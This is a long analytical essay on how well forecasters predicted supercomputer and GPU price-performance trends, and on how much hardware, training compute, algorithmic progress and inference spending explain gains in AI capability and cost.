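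After forecasters misjudged the start of the spike, a smaller group misjudged its end. In February 2022, NavinF (2022), in *When will used/pre-owned RTX30 series Nvidia GPUs suitable for deep learning sell*, asked Metaculus users when second-hand cards of the then-current generation would sell below their retail price. The community predicted August 2023, but it happened on 31 May 2022. Only 15 people took part, so this is weak evidence about forecasters in general, but it fits a common pattern of people expecting current prices to last.

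The best GPU's ratio later recovered to 80.1. Metaculus lists this as the third outcome in the group but gives no date. The most likely date is 14 February 2023, because Metaculus' *Contests* describes the last round as covering two years ahead and then six years or more, and the tournament's other two-year questions mostly resolved on or about that day. Prieto's analysis does not include the question, and the outcome is listed without a median forecast, so nobody can judge whether forecasters predicted it correctly.

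The ratio of 80.1 is close to the trend in participants' forecasts. Their medians for June 2021 and January 2022 rise by 9.4% in seven months, or about 16% a year, and continuing at that rate until February 2023 gives a ratio of about 81. If the February 2023 date is right, participants had a good idea of the trend but were badly wrong about both dates in between.

From January 2022 to February 2023, the ratio rose about 3.5-fold, mostly because graphics card prices returned to normal after the spike. Calculating a trend from those two outcomes would lead to the false conclusion that the cards were improving faster than ever.

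### Prieto's analysis

By June 2023, 69 of the tournament's 111 questions had clear outcomes. To check for bias, Prieto found each outcome's percentile in the forecast distribution, reversing the scale for questions where a lower number meant faster progress. If forecasts are unbiased, these percentiles should be spread evenly from 0 to 100. A cluster at low percentiles means that forecasters expected too much progress.

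Prieto found no evidence of bias across all 69 questions taken together, because errors in opposite directions offset each other. Participants underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated compute and the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, though this could be chance.

Prieto raises the possibility that AI was improving surprisingly fast on well-defined benchmarks while the attention it received and its real-world effect lagged behind, but gives reasons to doubt this. Supercomputers on the TOP500 mostly run simulations, and some of the fastest have no GPUs, so it is unclear what an overestimate of their total has to do with AI. Most of the questions also resolved before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

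The evidence on compute is also thinner than it looks. Only ten of the 69 questions were about compute:

| Subject | Questions | Outcomes below the median forecast |
|---|---|---|
| TOP500 total | 3 | 3 |
| Speed of the No. 1 machine | 1 | 1 |
| US share of the TOP500 total | 2 | 0 |
| G3D Mark per dollar | 2 | 2 |
| Largest training run | 2 | 2 |

Excluding the US share, which is a poor measure of how much compute there is, all eight outcomes fell below the median forecast. If the questions were independent and forecasters had no bias, this would happen by chance only 0.4% of the time (1 in 2⁸). But the questions cover only four subjects, and one price spike caused both GPU misses. With four independent subjects, the chance rises to 1 in 16, or 6%. Frontier affected both the TOP500 total and the speed of the No. 1 machine, so counting three subjects may be fairer, which gives 1 in 8.

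The result for the largest training run is doubtful for another reason. Metaculus asked for the most compute anyone had used to train a model by February 2023, in petaFLOP/s-days. One petaFLOP/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The median forecast was 57,278, or about 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the recorded outcome was 31,713, or 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 with about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and released it a month later. GPT-4's training compute was four times the median forecast and twice the 75th percentile, so participants underestimated the largest run that had taken place, although they overestimated the largest one disclosed.

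Prieto also measured accuracy with a log score, which compares the probability density a forecast gave to the true answer with that of a flat forecast over the whole range. A score of zero means the forecast did as well as the flat one, and a negative score means it did worse. The average was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all resolved numerical questions on Metaculus, and about 70% of forecasts had a positive score. Accuracy did not get noticeably worse with longer horizons or better with more participants.

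| Question | Log score |
|---|---|
| TOP500 total, June 2021 | −0.10 |
| TOP500 total, November 2021 | 0.88 |
| TOP500 total, November 2022 | 1.71 |
| G3D Mark per dollar, June 2021 | −8.07 |
| G3D Mark per dollar, January 2022 | −5.67 |

These scores depend on the range that Metaculus chose. The November 2021 forecast of the TOP500 total scored better than the June forecast, even though its error was more than twice as large. The November range ran from 2.4 to 7.5 exaFLOP/s, compared with 2.4 to 4 in June, so a flat forecast was easier to beat.

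Forecasters did better on an earlier, smaller set of Metaculus questions from late 2019 and early 2020. The participants, a mix of top forecasters and AI safety experts, had an average log score of 1.77 on 11 numerical questions, with no sign of bias. The earlier questions may have been easier, so the comparison does not prove that experts forecast better.

The underestimation of benchmarks also doesn't seem to be permanent. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* checked a survey of forecasts for five benchmarks related to AI research and found that the median forecasts were mostly accurate.

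### Forecasts for 2030

Several long-range questions have no outcome yet, though Metaculus has stopped taking forecasts on most of them. The best known is about the speed of the No. 1 machine on the June 2030 list. Metaculus' *What will the the performance be of the top-performing supercomputer (in exaFLOPS)* (2021) shows a median of 49.9 exaFLOP/s from 53 forecasters, with a middle 50% of 20.1–113.9. It was open from January 2021 to March 2025.

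To reach the median forecast, LineShine's 2.198 exaFLOP/s would have to grow 23-fold in just over three and a half years, or about 2.4-fold a year. The average since 1993 is 1.68-fold a year, which would give about 14 exaFLOP/s in June 2030. The slower pace since 2013, about 1.37-fold a year, would give about 7 exaFLOP/s. Both figures are below the middle 50% of the forecast, so the forecast now looks much too high.

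A company could in principle change this by submitting a giant AI data centre, but the newest AI chips are slow at FP64. Reaching 50 exaFLOP/s would take about 36 million GB300s, even at their full theoretical speed.

Many forecasters seem not to have revisited their answers. The forecast gives a 3.7% chance that the No. 1 machine in 2030 will be slower than 0.5 exaFLOP/s, although the top machine had been more than twice that fast for almost three years when the question closed. This could happen only if every machine above 0.5 exaFLOP/s left the list.

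Forecasts on another question have been wrong in the opposite direction. In Metaculus' *What will be Top500's #1 performing supercomputer as a multiple* (2018), the median forecast for the ratio of the No. 1 machine's speed to No. 500's in 2030 is 254, and the middle 50% is 159–376. The ratio was already about 335 in November 2020 and is now about 770. If the entry threshold keeps growing 14% a year, it will reach about 4.6 petaFLOP/s by June 2030. A ratio of 254 would then put the No. 1 machine at 1.2 exaFLOP/s, barely half as fast as LineShine.

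Metaculus shows two more medians for the TOP500 total, 20.8 exaFLOP/s (middle 50% 14.3–32) and 78.4 (43.6–139), but does not specify which editions they refer to, so their accuracy cannot be judged yet. If the total keeps growing about 42% a year from 19.57, it will pass 20.8 by the June 2027 edition and 78.4 around the end of 2030. A forecast of 20.8 would be very close for November 2026 but far too low for 2028.

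The two remaining GPU medians, 213 and 236 G3D Marks per dollar, have the same problem. A clearer question about gaming cards, open until September 2030, is how fast a $400 Nvidia card will be in December 2030 if Nvidia's RTX 4060 counts as 100. Metaculus' *What will be the relative performance of a $400 GPU* (2024) has a median of 241 (middle 50% 183–329), from only six forecasters. That implies that speed will grow about 15% a year from July 2024, when the question opened. Performance per dollar would grow somewhat more slowly, because the RTX 4060 sold for under $400. Both rates are well below the growth in AI chips' performance per dollar.

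### The error on a single date

A fitted trend and a forecast for one date have different errors. With y as the value of a series at time t, the usual model is:

ln y(t) = a + bt + e(t)

Here b is the trend's growth rate and e(t) is how far the series is from the trend on date t. A published confidence interval for a doubling time covers the uncertainty in b. A forecast for 14 January 2022 must also allow for e(t), which can be much larger.

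In Epoch AI's 2022 study of GPU prices, the 95% interval for the doubling time of performance per dollar was 2.54 to 3.52 years for the best-value GPU in each month. That is equivalent to a continuous growth rate of 0.235 a year, plus or minus 0.038. The June 2021 miss, relative to the median forecast, was ln(40.8 / 62.9) = −0.43. An error of 0.038 a year in the growth rate would take about 11 years to produce a miss that large. For a forecast a year or two ahead, uncertainty in the trend therefore matters very little compared with the risk of a price spike.

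The study used launch prices, so its scatter also doesn't show how much shop prices vary. A forecaster who needs a shop-price ratio can estimate its uncertainty from how far shop prices have moved in the past, including during shortages. Shortages are common enough to matter, since B200 rental prices rose 120% between January and October 2026. The resulting errors also last for months, so forecasts for two questions seven months apart can both be wrong for the same reason.

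One or two large machines can make the TOP500 total deviate substantially from a forecast. Without LineShine, the total would have grown 16% in the year to November 2026. The same growth over the next year would give 22.7 exaFLOP/s in November 2027. One new machine of LineShine's size would raise this to 24.9, and two would raise it to 27.1. Extrapolating the growth rate since 2020 gives about 28.

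If one such machine has a 50% chance of arriving in time, the average of the first two cases is 23.8, which neither case produces. A forecaster would do better to list the large machines under construction, estimate the chance that each will run HPL and that its owner will submit it by the deadline, and add the results to the growth of the rest of the list. The trend is still a useful check, since it was more accurate than the crowd on all three dates in the tournament, but it is smooth because it averages over many years in which large machines arrived early or late.

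## Whether hardware trends indicate AI capability

A new machine on the TOP500 list, or a GPU with more speed per dollar, doesn't make any AI model more capable by itself. Forecasters who treat either series as a sign of AI progress rely on four premises:

1. The series track the hardware that AI developers use.
2. Better hardware leads to more training compute.
3. More training compute makes models more capable.
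4. Nothing else changes capability enough to hide the effect of hardware.

The first premise fails for the TOP500 total, which leaves out most AI hardware and measures speed in a number format that AI training doesn't use. GPU performance per dollar fits the premise better if it covers AI chips and low-precision formats, though it doesn't reflect the slower growth of memory bandwidth. The second premise is true, but performance per dollar accounts for only a sixth to a quarter of the growth in training compute, and higher spending accounts for the rest. So even if more compute always meant more capability, developers' budgets would be a better guide to AI progress than chip prices.

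### Scaling laws

The case for the third premise begins with scaling laws. A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts: for each token, it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. Some loss is unavoidable because nobody can predict text perfectly. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues described the loss of a model with N parameters, trained on D tokens, as:

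L = E + a/N^α + b/D^β

Here E is the unavoidable part, and the other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. If a developer divides compute well between a larger model and more data, the avoidable loss follows a simple power law in training compute, C:

L − E = A × C^(−k)

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, calculate from Hoffmann and colleagues' results that halving the avoidable loss takes about 90 times as much compute. Developers whose compute grows fivefold a year would reach that in 2.8 years. With a flat budget and performance per dollar rising 49% a year, it would take about 11 years.

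The exponent k varies between studies. Hoffmann and colleagues found 0.154. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found 0.093 for small models, using different data and a different way of splitting text into tokens. At that value, halving the loss would take about 1,700 times as much compute. Loss falls predictably within one experimental setup, but the rate doesn't reliably apply to another.

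### From prediction error to useful skill

Lower loss is not itself a useful skill. Fogelson and colleagues build on earlier work to show how one might turn into the other. Suppose a model must get T tokens right in a row to answer a question. If the tokens are independent and L is the avoidable loss per token, then:

accuracy = e^(−L × T)

The table applies this formula to a short and a long answer, with an assumed starting loss of 0.04.

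| Training compute | Avoidable loss | Accuracy, 10 tokens | Accuracy, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.04 | 67% | 2% |
| 90× | 0.02 | 82% | 14% |
| 8,100× | 0.01 | 90% | 37% |
| 729,000× | 0.005 | 95% | 61% |

With the same steady fall in loss, the model improves slightly on the short task, which it could mostly do already, and goes from almost always failing the long task to usually completing it. Real models can notice and correct mistakes, so the exact percentages mean little. But the formula helps explain why a skill can seem to appear suddenly while loss falls smoothly, and why a scaling law for loss isn't enough to predict when that will happen.

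Good benchmark scores don't guarantee useful work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports a November 2026 test of six models on tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None met the standard for an employee, including the two that scored highest on its capabilities index. Benchmarks can also lead people to underestimate AI's effects. Survey participants who did well at forecasting most 2025 benchmark scores expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but Epoch AI puts the actual figure at $30.4 billion.

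### Compute and benchmark scores

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, to its training compute, release period and developer:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + remainder

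y is the score as a fraction, corrected for guessing. The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer, which has no upper limit. Ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, enough to raise a score from 30% to 49%, or from 80% to 90%.

Across all 809 models, compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores. Another 47% remained unexplained even after accounting for release period and developer. Compute mattered much more at the top. The best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30.2%, and the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 84.6%. Mertens and colleagues split the improvement as follows:

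| Cause | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 |
| Algorithmic progress shared by all developers | +0.7 |
| The developer's own methods | +0.3 |
| Factors specific to the model | −1.3 |
| Total (rounded) | +2.5 |

Mertens and colleagues' figure for GPT-4.5's training compute looks wrong. They put it at 10^27.6 (about 4 × 10²⁷) FLOP, roughly four times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, a later model. If their figure is ten times too high, compute contributed about 2.1 instead of 2.9, and most of GPT-4.5's apparent inefficiency (the −1.3) disappears. Compute would still be the largest factor. It also remained the largest when they left out all models whose compute figures came from the same website, LifeArchitect.ai.

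The study supports the premise that more compute makes the best models better, but only for models that answer without a long reasoning phase, because Mertens and colleagues excluded the others. It also shows that compute is a poor predictor of an individual model's quality. Among models from the same developer and period, those at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

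How much compute seems to matter also depends on the scale used to measure capability. At Mertens and colleagues' rate, 100 times as much compute raises a score of 50% to 83%, but a score of 95% only to 99%, even though the odds of a correct answer rise about fivefold in both cases. Fogelson and colleagues prove that on any measure with an upper limit, a developer with a fixed budget eventually catches up with one whose compute grows exponentially faster, as long as both benefit from better chips and methods. On a measure without an upper limit, the gap between the two developers can last.

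They give the example of two software engineers. One checks an AI agent's code every few hours and wants as few mistakes as possible in between. The other wants the agent to work alone for as long as possible. The engineer who checks often will eventually notice little difference between a cheap model and an expensive one, while the other will keep gaining from larger models.

Neither engineer's measure is the correct one. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that, unlike temperature scales, no measure of AI capability has units of equal size. If so, nobody can say without qualification that a given increase in compute produced a large or small increase in capability.

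### Compute and task length

The best-known capability measure without an upper limit comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimates the length of software tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take people. This length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) tested whether the length of tasks AI models can complete follows compute. It compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family share nearly the same training methods, so compute is the main difference between them.

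On logarithmic scales, task length rose in a roughly straight line over about four orders of magnitude of compute. A single slope for both model families explained 91% of the variation within them, or 95% after correcting for how well each model's training data matched its size. The evidence is limited to 30 data points, and Whitfill and colleagues inferred many of the task lengths from benchmark scores. The line also flattens somewhat for the largest models.

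Comparisons within a model family are useful because they separate the effect of compute from the effect of time. Among models from different years, capability rises with both training compute and release date, as Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* points out, so a strong correlation with compute could partly reflect better methods. Compute figures are also scarce for recent closed models.

Compute does much worse at explaining changes in the speed of progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index puts results from nearly 40 benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024, and that METR's task lengths began growing 40% faster later that year. Training compute shows no matching acceleration. The growth in computing power of AI chips sold even slowed, from about sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year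 since, according to Epoch AI.

A forecaster who watched only hardware would have had no reason to expect faster progress in 2024. Similarly, Prieto found that Metaculus forecasters overestimated compute but underestimated benchmark results. Lewis's objection applies to the index too, because a point gained in 2025 may not represent the same improvement as one gained in 2023. But METR's separate measure also sped up in 2024, so the acceleration is less likely to come only from the index's scale.

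The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. This change of method is relevant to the fourth premise, that no other factor obscures the effect of hardware.

### Algorithmic progress

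Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets a model reach the same performance with less compute. If methods improve threefold in a year, a model trained with the same amount of compute as last year performs as if it had used three times as much. Researchers call the product of actual compute and this multiplier effective compute.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three well-known estimates of yearly progress. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, which is 2.8-fold progress a year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about fourfold in 2025. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found about threefold. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI measured savings in training and *The Price of Progress* measured savings in running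 models.

| Estimate | Gain a year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.1× | Experiments on small models, extrapolated |
| Epoch AI | 2.8× | Published language models, 2012–2023 |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3× | Cost of running models, 2024–2025 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5× | Task length |
| Mertens and colleagues | 3.5× | MMLU-Pro scores |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | 60× | Smallest training run to match an earlier model |

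The annual rate for Mertens and colleagues is calculated from their 7.5-fold gain between the first and last of three periods. The midpoints of those two periods are about 1.6 years apart. In their regression, the entire gain occurs between the first and second periods. Progress in methods may therefore come in jumps, and an average annual rate can be misleading in a short-term forecast.

The last row of the table comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the smallest training run that reaches each level on a capability index, then combines the trends using subjective weights. Mertens and colleagues found almost as steep a decline in the compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro. In little more than two years, it fell 50-fold among major developers and nearly 8,000-fold when they included small ones.

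Such figures describe how quickly developers can reproduce an existing capability with little compute. They are a poor guide to the frontier, partly because a developer can train a small model on a large model's answers, and the small model then benefits from compute that isn't counted in its own total. Unusual models also tend to set the record for the smallest training run, including any that a developer has tuned for the test.

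Still, cheap copying makes it harder to infer capability from hardware. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a single consumer GPU are at most about a year behind the frontier. The owner of such a GPU can run a much better model each year without buying new hardware.

Better data may account for much of this progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared the gains from moving from GPT-2's design to that of the more recent OLMo-2 with the gains from moving from a 2019 dataset of about 9 billion tokens to a much larger, carefully filtered one from 2025. The data contributed more, although Patel and Han call it naive to conclude that work on models hardly mattered. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) makes a similar case but reports signs that new architectures and training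 methods have begun to contribute more.

### How much algorithmic progress depends on scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach and colleagues, is the most direct challenge to treating algorithms as a separate cause. An earlier study by Ho and colleagues had found that language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce this gain by testing the main innovations on small models.

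They could find only a fraction of it. The innovations they tested gave a combined saving of 7.9-fold, less than the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate savings. Adding published estimates for innovations they had not tested still left the total below 100-fold.

They then compared transformers, the design behind most current language models, with LSTMs, an older design, at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023 gives three factors:

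- the switch from LSTMs to transformers: 352×
- a better balance between model size and training data: 3.7×
- all the other innovations they counted: 2.6×

These multiply to about 3,400. The first two grow with compute and make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. By this account, a developer who still trained small models in 2023 had gained little from a decade of research, and much of what looks like algorithmic progress came from the growth of compute.

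The measured rate also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models, which activate only part of the network for each token. The models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at twofold.

The main weakness is the extrapolation, because the largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters and few researchers have worked out how best to scale LSTMs. Better LSTM settings could shrink the 352-fold advantage. However, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the designs' scaling exponents by 25% in either direction.

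Their evidence also stops in 2023, before reasoning models. It is good evidence that past estimates credited algorithms with gains that needed growing compute, but weaker evidence that future innovations will also need it.

### Compute spent on answering

A model also uses compute when it answers, about 2 FLOP per active parameter for every token it writes. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, a 100-token answer takes about 2 × 10¹³ FLOP. If the model first writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, the total is about 100 times as high, with no change in its training compute.

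The extra work can improve results substantially, but it can also be expensive. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models improved results as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would have. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a puzzle test, and *The Price of Progress* found that the cost of running the record-holding model on three benchmarks rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year.

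Part of recent AI progress reflects higher spending per answer. *The Price of Progress* found that holding the cost of running a model fixed reduced the rate of improvement by about half on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, but by only about 15% on AIME, a mathematics test.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that task lengths still doubled about every three months when it excluded results above various cost limits. Models may succeed mostly on tasks that are cheap for their length, which would make the limits less strict than they seem. But both analyses suggest that spending per answer explains only part of the improvement.

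The compute a model uses to answer questions makes training compute a less reliable measure of capability. It affects hardware measures less, because the same chips are used for training and answering, and cheaper chips allow longer reasoning for the same money. But developers make business decisions about how much of their hardware to use for answering and how long to let a model reason, and neither the TOP500 total nor a price-performance series includes that information.

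### The 13-fold fall in cost

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance falls much faster than the cost of computation. If hardware were the main reason that AI improves, the two would fall at about the same rate. The paper summarises an Epoch AI study of five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. For each score and date, the study finds the cheapest model that could reach that score, counting all the tokens the model uses as well as the price per token.

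The cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 could reach that score for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did so for $0.0004 a question, about 725 times less. The score is adjusted for guessing and means 81.25% of answers were correct, according to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*.

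AI chip performance per dollar rises only 1.49-fold a year, which leaves most of the fall unexplained:

13 / 1.49 ≈ 8.7

If costs fall 13-fold a year and hardware accounts for a 1.49-fold reduction, other causes would have to cut costs almost ninefold a year. On a logarithmic scale, hardware's share of the decline is ln 1.49 / ln 13, or about 16%. The result depends somewhat on the hardware figure.

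| Hardware gain per dollar, a year | Left for other causes | Hardware's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1.36× (low end of Epoch AI's range) | 9.6× | 12% |
| 1.49× (central estimate) | 8.7× | 16% |
| 1.66× (high end) | 7.8× | 20% |
| 2.64× (allowing for memory and connections) | 4.9× | 38% |

The last row allows for improvements that theoretical speed misses. Over one year, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, a ratio of 1.77. Multiplying 1.49 by this ratio gives 2.64. That is probably too high, because the two rates cover different years and answering exam questions is not agent work. GPU rental prices rose in 2026, so companies that rent their chips got less help from hardware than the figure in any row.

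#### What the two figures measure

The division is only a rough guide, because the 13-fold figure describes the price of an answer, while the 1.49-fold figure describes the price of a chip. An answer's price includes the seller's profit or loss, so a company can make AI cheaper without any technical progress by lowering its margin or selling below cost to win customers.

*The Price of Progress* tries to separate these causes. Anyone can run an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. The researchers treat the gap between the price trend for open-weight models and the trend for all models as the effect of competition. They then divide the fall in open-weight prices by the fall in hardware prices and attribute the rest to algorithms.

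| Cause of the annual fall in cost | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1.15× | 2.5× |
| Hardware | 1.43× | 1.43× |
| Algorithms | 3.2× | 3.3× |
| All causes | 5.3× | 11.7× |

The hardware factor of 1.43 seems slightly too high. It comes from treating Epoch AI's earlier estimate of a 30% annual rise in performance per dollar as a 30% fall in cost. A 30% rise is a factor of 1.3, which would make the factor for algorithms about 3.5 on GPQA Diamond and 3.6 on AIME. The ranges are also wide, and the 90% interval for algorithms on GPQA Diamond runs from 1.5 to 6.8. But hardware accounts for less than half of the fall in cost on both tests, even though the totals are lower than Roodman and Bye's.

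The chip series also averages over everything buyers bought, while the 13-fold series measures savings for a customer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model. Few customers do this, so most save less. Developers may also train models for well-known tests, which lowers the cost of a given score more than the cost of useful work.

The cost of a given score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, but at only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest this is because the first company to reach a new level can charge a premium until competitors arrive. At the later rate, hardware's share rises from 16% to about 26%.

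The 13-fold figure concerns capabilities that already exist, which is the largest difference for a forecaster. New capabilities have become more expensive, with the cost of training leading models rising 3.5-fold a year. The contrast therefore shows that chip prices explain little of how fast existing AI gets cheaper, but not that developers could have built the best models without much more hardware.

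### Compute as an input to research

Dividing 13 by 1.49 treats hardware and algorithms as separate causes, but researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which need compute. If cheaper chips allow more experiments, some of the progress attributed to algorithms is due to hardware.

Whitfill and colleagues put this into a model. Algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute and becomes harder as researchers use up the easier ideas. Over time, this gives:

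growth of algorithms = (λ/β) × growth of experimental compute

Here λ is the benefit of extra experiments and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, then:

growth of task length = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

where γ is the effect of effective compute on task length. All growth rates are logarithmic. In this model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of task length, because algorithms slow down too.

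To illustrate how much this could change the division of credit, suppose that each year training compute grows fivefold and algorithms improve threefold, and that performance per dollar accounts for the same share of growth in experimental compute as in training compute.

| Part of algorithmic progress due to experimental compute | Share of growth in effective compute due to all compute | Share due to performance per dollar |
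|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 15% |
| Half | 80% | 20% |
| All | 100% | 25% |

If experiments drive all algorithmic progress, the share of progress due to compute rises from 59% to 100%. But the share due to cheaper chips rises only from 15% to 25%, because most of the growth in compute comes from spending. The research argument therefore greatly strengthens the case for tracking total AI compute, but only modestly strengthens the case for tracking GPU performance per dollar.

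Two findings support the argument. From 2018 to 2025, OpenAI's research and training compute grew at nearly the same rate as the length of the tasks its models could complete. The experiments on LSTMs and transformers suggest that some innovations show their full value only at large scale, so a laboratory with little compute might not recognise them.

Other evidence counts against using hardware trends as an indicator of capability. Any two quantities that grow steadily over the same years will appear to move together, so the match at OpenAI doesn't show that compute caused the improvement. The 41-fold differences in efficiency between models from the same developer suggest that method matters a great deal even when resources are similar, though some methods may have come from experiments that used a lot of compute. Capabilities also improved faster in 2024 without a matching rise in the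 growth rate of compute.

Whitfill and colleagues also assume that compute, rather than researchers' labour, limits progress. They acknowledge that this rules out AI systems taking over research and rapidly improving algorithms on existing hardware. In a version of the model that includes labour, a slowdown in compute growth slows progress less if the supply of research labour keeps growing.

The assumption greatly affects forecasts. Using OpenAI's spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028, Whitfill and colleagues estimate that models will reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years.

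Researchers also disagree about how soon such a slowdown would appear. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, algorithmic progress adjusts to a new growth rate of compute within months, or slightly longer when compute growth is slowing. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) suggests a lag of perhaps two to three years. With a lag that long, hardware trends could give early warning of a slowdown in AI, but a comparison of compute and capability in the same year would not show the connection. Compute grew quickly throughout the years these studies cover, so their data don't show which view is right.
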